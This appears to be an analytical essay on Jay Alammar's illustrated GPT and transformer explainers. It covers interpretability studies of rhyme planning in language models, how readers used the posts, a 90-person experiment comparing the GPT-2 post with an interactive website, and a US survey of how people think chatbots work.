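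Alammar gave the largest GPT-2 the words "William Shakespeare was born in the year", and it correctly continued with "1564", while the smaller versions got the date wrong. The largest model produced the date as two tokens. For the first, "15", the name received 53% of the importance, "year" 22% and "born" 14%. This suggests that the model was responding to the right words, but it doesn't show where the date is stored or how the model retrieved it.

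Another display shows the activity of neurons, which here are the 3,072 numbers in the middle of each feed-forward network. Alammar had DistilGPT2, a reduced GPT-2 with six layers, continue the sequence "1, 2, 3". He recorded all 18,432 neurons and used a standard statistical method to summarize their activity as two patterns. One was strong when the model produced a number and the other when it produced a comma. The patterns overlap, since 4,365 of the 5,449 neurons in the number pattern also belong to the comma pattern.

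Alammar noted under a list of European Union countries that he had "cherry-picked" the output and that other runs included China and Mexico.

Alammar (2021), in *Ecco*, described the library for researchers and added an example in which the layers rank two words differently. After "The keys to the cabinet", DistilGPT2's final output scores "are" above "is". But when Alammar converted each layer's output to token scores, "is" ranked higher in the first five layers, and only the last layer reversed the order. The display does not explain why. He advised researchers to use such pictures to form hypotheses they could then test. On its download page, he calls Ecco an alpha release of a research project, not ready for production use.

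### Planning a rhyme

Researchers usually test a hypothesis about a model by changing something inside it and seeing whether the output changes as predicted. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this at the AI company Anthropic with its model Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They asked, among other things, how a program that predicts one token at a time manages to rhyme. They expected to find that it writes most of the line and then picks a word that fits.

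Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had built a substitute for the model's feed-forward networks out of 30 million "features", units that are mostly inactive and often correspond to a recognizable idea. They traced which features had influenced the word "rabbit" and found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

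They then suppressed the "rabbit" features in the original model, which made it write a different line ending in "habit". In 25 other poems, they activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the chosen word 70% of the time.

This is consistent with Alammar's drawings, since Claude still produces one token at a time. But the vector at the line break can hold more than a prediction of the next token, and every later token can use it through self-attention. A model can prepare for words beyond the next one, though readers might infer otherwise from his phone keyboard comparison.

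The method has large gaps. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tracing gave them a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are successes. The substitute also only approximates the model, so the interventions are stronger evidence than the tracing.

Attempts to find the same thing in openly available models have given mixed results. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan*, used a simpler technique on 23 models. They averaged a model's internal activity over many lines with one rhyme, did the same for another rhyme, and added the difference at the end of a new first line. This changed the rhyme of the second line. That alone is weak evidence of planning, because a model could use the altered word only when it reached the rhyme. But the words before the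 rhyme changed too. For example, a line that had ended in "sing" became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The researchers concluded that models with as few as a billion parameters plan.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, were more cautious. They tested five sizes of Qwen-3 on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where a model has to anticipate "accountant" to write "an" rather than "a". Only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, did this reliably, and suppressing its features for the upcoming noun made it worse at choosing "an". In rhyming couplets, even the large models seldom planned far ahead.

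Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation*, looked for a plan for the rhyme at the line break in models of up to 2.6 billion parameters and didn't find one. The most direct test replaced everything Gemma 2 2B had computed at the line break with the values from a nearly identical poem that called for a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference small enough to be chance. Jacopin calls this "a boundary condition rather than a refutation", since Claude 3.5 Haiku is far larger and small models may choose the rhyme only when they reach it.

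## Who used the posts and how well they teach

The earliest evidence that people read Alammar's posts is votes on Hacker News, which has a broad audience of programmers, and on the more specialized Reddit forum r/MachineLearning. Alammar gives the scores at the top of his posts, often with links to translations.

| Post | Hacker News | r/MachineLearning | Translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Illustrated Transformer* (2018) | 65 points, 4 comments | 29 points, 3 comments | 13 |
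| *The Illustrated GPT-2* (2019) | 64 points, 3 comments | 219 points, 18 comments | At least 1 |
| *How GPT3 Works* (2020) | 397 points, 97 comments | 247 points, 27 comments | 5 |

The two GPT posts did about equally well on Reddit. On Hacker News, the GPT-3 post got six times as many points as the GPT-2 post, and 97 comments compared with 3. The difference probably has more to do with GPT-3 than with Alammar, who published at the height of that summer's excitement about the model.

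Votes are a poor guide to how far a post spreads. *The Illustrated Transformer* (2018) has the fewest votes in the table but the most translations, and Alammar says that courses at Stanford, Harvard, MIT, Princeton and Carnegie Mellon have featured it. His claim is only about that post, so it isn't evidence that students on those courses read the later ones, though they may have.

### Readers before ChatGPT

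Some early readers recommended the posts to others, as Willison did on his blog. In August 2020, someone with a background in mathematics and algorithms asked an online forum what to read about GPT-3, hoping to join the discussion without talking nonsense. One reply listed 22 links, four of them to Alammar's work: a programming notebook on word embeddings and the posts on the transformer, GPT-2 and GPT-3. Most of the others were to research papers, code and programming tutorials.

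A Korean blogger translated both GPT posts in December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT was released. The translator kept many technical terms in English so that readers would recognize them elsewhere, and set up the page to show the original paragraph when the reader hovers over the Korean one.

The Korean version of *How GPT3 Works* differs from the original in a few places. The translator added that the estimate of 355 GPU years assumes V100 chips. But where Alammar writes that the model's prediction "will be wrong", the translator writes "if the model's prediction is wrong". A Korean reader could wrongly conclude that training skips the examples a model gets right.

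Daniel Dugas wrote in *The GPT-3 Architecture, on a Napkin* that there were many brilliant posts about GPT-3, including some that visualized how it works. But he still needed "a crawl through several papers and blogs" before he was confident that he understood the design.

Dugas seems to have been missing the size of the table of numbers at each step, which he gives throughout his own guide. A full input is 2,048 rows of 12,288 numbers. Each of GPT-3's 96 attention heads produces 2,048 rows of 128 numbers, and joining the heads' results makes rows of 12,288 again. Alammar works through sizes like these for GPT-2, but in the GPT-3 post he gives little more than the number of tracks, layers and parameters. Dugas also covers residual connections, which *The Illustrated GPT-2* leaves out.

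Dugas, however, wrongly writes that GPT-3 calculates its position vectors from fixed sine waves. The original transformer did this, but GPT-2 and GPT-3 learn their position vectors in training, and Alammar correctly treats GPT-2's as part of the trained model. Dugas is no more help than Alammar on sparse attention, and admits that he hasn't taken the time to understand how it works.

### Use after ChatGPT

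Jay Mody published *GPT in 60 Lines of NumPy* on 30 January 2023. He calls *How GPT3 Works* "an excellent introduction to GPTs at a high level", sums up the idea in three lines and moves on to code. He writes for people who know Python and have some experience training neural networks, so Alammar's post serves as background reading before they write a working GPT-2 themselves.

Mody's running example, "not all heroes wear capes", is also the example in Dugas's guide, so Mody had probably read that guide too. Programmers were learning from several explainers at once, which makes it hard to say how much any one of them helped.

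In *AnimatedLLM*, a paper about a teaching tool, Kasner and Dušek (2026) name Alammar's 2018 and 2019 posts among the resources that help lay users understand language models, along with videos from the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown. They consider such materials useful for self-study but say the materials aren't interactive.

The researchers' alternative is a website where users can play, pause and step through animations of real models, including GPT-2. It is available in five languages. Users can only choose from prepared inputs because the researchers computed all the results in advance. The researchers showed early versions to high-school students and describe the feedback as generally positive, but they didn't compare the site with Alammar's posts.

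Kasner and Dušek are right that the GPT-2 post isn't interactive, but near the beginning Alammar recommends an interactive tool, the GPT-2 Explorer from the Allen Institute for AI. It shows ten likely next words with their probabilities and lets the user choose one and continue. Another group of researchers has used Alammar's post to test whether interactivity helps beginners learn.

### An experiment with 90 beginners

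*Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a free website of the same name that runs the smallest GPT-2 in the user's browser. Most of the team worked on it at Georgia Tech. Users type in their own text, watch it flow through the model as coloured bands, and click on a step to see the calculation. More than 563,000 people have used the site, according to Georgia Tech's *Transformer Explainer Shows How AI is More Math than Human*.

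Users can also adjust the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the program favours high-scoring tokens. The program divides every score by the temperature before applying softmax. Suppose "orders" and "law" are the only candidates, with chances of 75% and 25% at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the odds of "orders" from 3:1 to 9:1, or a 90% chance. Raising it to 2 lowers them to about 1.7:1, or 63%.

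To find out whether the website teaches better than ordinary materials, Cho and colleagues recruited people through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. All said they were interested in how text-generating AI works but didn't understand it, though 30% of the final participants had a background in computer science or information technology.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to *The Illustrated GPT-2*, a 3Blue1Brown video series on transformers, or the website. They picked Alammar's blog because it came first in Google searches such as "Transformer explained". They cut the post and the videos down to what was relevant to six learning objectives, so that each would take about 30 minutes to get through. Participants could study for up to 45 minutes, then took a seven-question multiple-choice quiz without being able to look back at the material.

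Three university instructors helped set the objectives and review the quiz questions. Two of them are co-authors of the paper, so the people who built the website had a say in what counted as learning, though this doesn't mean the quiz was unfair.

The researchers excluded 38 of the 128 initial participants, which left 30 in each group. They removed people who missed more than one of three easy questions about their material, rushed through the quiz, or studied for five minutes or less. Some screening makes sense in a paid online study, but people who find a text hard may be the most likely to give up on it, and excluding them could make that text look better than it is. The screening could also have helped the website, because one of the easy questions for the website group was about the range of the temperature slider, which favoured people who had noticed a setting that was also on the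 quiz.

The website group got 154 of 210 answers right (73.3%), significantly better than either the post group or the video group (p = 0.021 for each comparison). The p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large by chance if the materials were equally effective. A rough calculation from the p-value and the group sizes suggests that the post's readers scored around 60%, or about one fewer correct answer out of seven.

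Cho and colleagues used one-sided tests, so they checked only whether the website was better, not whether it was worse. Two-sided tests, which allow for both, would give p-values about twice as high. By convention, researchers call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

| Website compared with the GPT-2 post | Reported p-value | Approximate two-sided value |
|---|---|---|
| Whole quiz | 0.021 | 0.042 |
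| Question on choosing the next token | 0.011 | 0.022 |
| Questions on self-attention | 0.056 | 0.112 |
| Participants' rating of their own understanding | 0.006 | 0.012 |
| Overall rating of the experience | 0.026 | 0.052 |
| Mental demand (lower for the website) | 0.044 | 0.088 |

The website's advantage on the quiz would still be significant, but the finding that the post was more mentally demanding would not, so that finding is much less certain.

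The question on choosing the next token was about how "top-k" or "temperature" affects the text. The website has a slider for each. Alammar explains top-k in a few sentences and doesn't cover temperature. The researchers limited the quiz to concepts found in all three materials, and knowing about top-k may have been enough to answer. Still, some of the post's disadvantage on this question could come from what it covers rather than from its being a static page. The same may be true of a question about why models use multiple attention heads, since Alammar spends more time on how GPT-2 splits its vectors among the heads than on why it does so.

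Some evidence suggests that interactivity itself helped. When the researchers asked the website group what had helped most, 26 of the 30 mentioned it. The group did comparatively badly on the feed-forward network, the only learning objective without its own interactive element on the website. But that topic could be harder, or the website could explain it less well.

In an earlier test, 145 people compared a version of the website with a static blog post, and 74% preferred the website. Some of them hadn't known what to look at first, so the researchers added a text card that explains the model in 20 steps and tells users what to try. Participants in the final experiment rated this card as the most useful feature. The website may therefore have done better than Alammar's post partly because the card, like a post, takes the reader through the material in order. To isolate the effect of the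 interactive controls, the researchers would have needed another group with the same card and pictures but no controls.

The people who watched the videos were overconfident. They rated their understanding about as highly as the website group did, but their quiz results were as low as those of the post's readers. One viewer rated their understanding 4 out of 5, then admitted during the quiz that they didn't really remember the details. The post's readers rated themselves lower, so they seem to have judged what they had learned more realistically.

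None of the materials was easy for beginners. Participants in the post and video groups complained of too many charts and technical terms, and even the website scored only 3.07 out of 5 for clarity. The instructors had warned that layer normalization and residual connections could overwhelm people new to the subject. The website shows both only as dots and lines, with an optional explanation. A beginner with half an hour might therefore not miss what Alammar left out.

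The experiment doesn't show how much anyone learned from the post, because nobody took the quiz before studying and there was no group that studied nothing. A result of around 60% would be impressive if people could score 30% by guessing and general knowledge, but it would mean the post taught them very little if they could score 55% that way.

The participants also took the quiz straight after studying, so it is unknown how much they remembered a week later. The researchers deliberately left out detailed mathematics, to which Alammar devotes much of the second half of his post. Someone who learned to program masked self-attention would have got no credit for it. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about which material is best for readers like Mody's, who use such explanations to prepare for writing code.

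### What Americans think chatbots do

Few members of the general public know even the basic idea behind both posts. In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the polling company Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 adults in the United States. They made their data public, and *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a post on an education researcher's blog, gives the results for a question about what a chatbot does when someone asks it something:

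| Answer | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Guesses which words should come next, based on learned patterns | 28% |
| Looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passes the question to a person who writes the answer | 6% |

The database answer is more understandable given that many chatbots could search the web by 2025. But they still wrote their answers one token at a time, and people who believe a chatbot retrieves exact answers have little reason to expect it to make things up. Only 51% knew that chatbots make things up. Asked how AI learns to write, 39% correctly chose reading huge amounts of text, while 33% thought programmers had written down rules.

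These figures describe public understanding five or six years after Alammar wrote his posts. They don't measure the posts' effect, because they combine people who had read the posts with people who hadn't. A survey of this size would also be unlikely to detect an effect. Even if all 563,000 users of Transformer Explainer were American adults, a sample of 2,301 would include only about five of them.

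People don't seem to learn how chatbots work by using them. Among regular users, 27% chose the answer about guessing the next words and 44% chose the one about a database, almost the same as in the whole sample.
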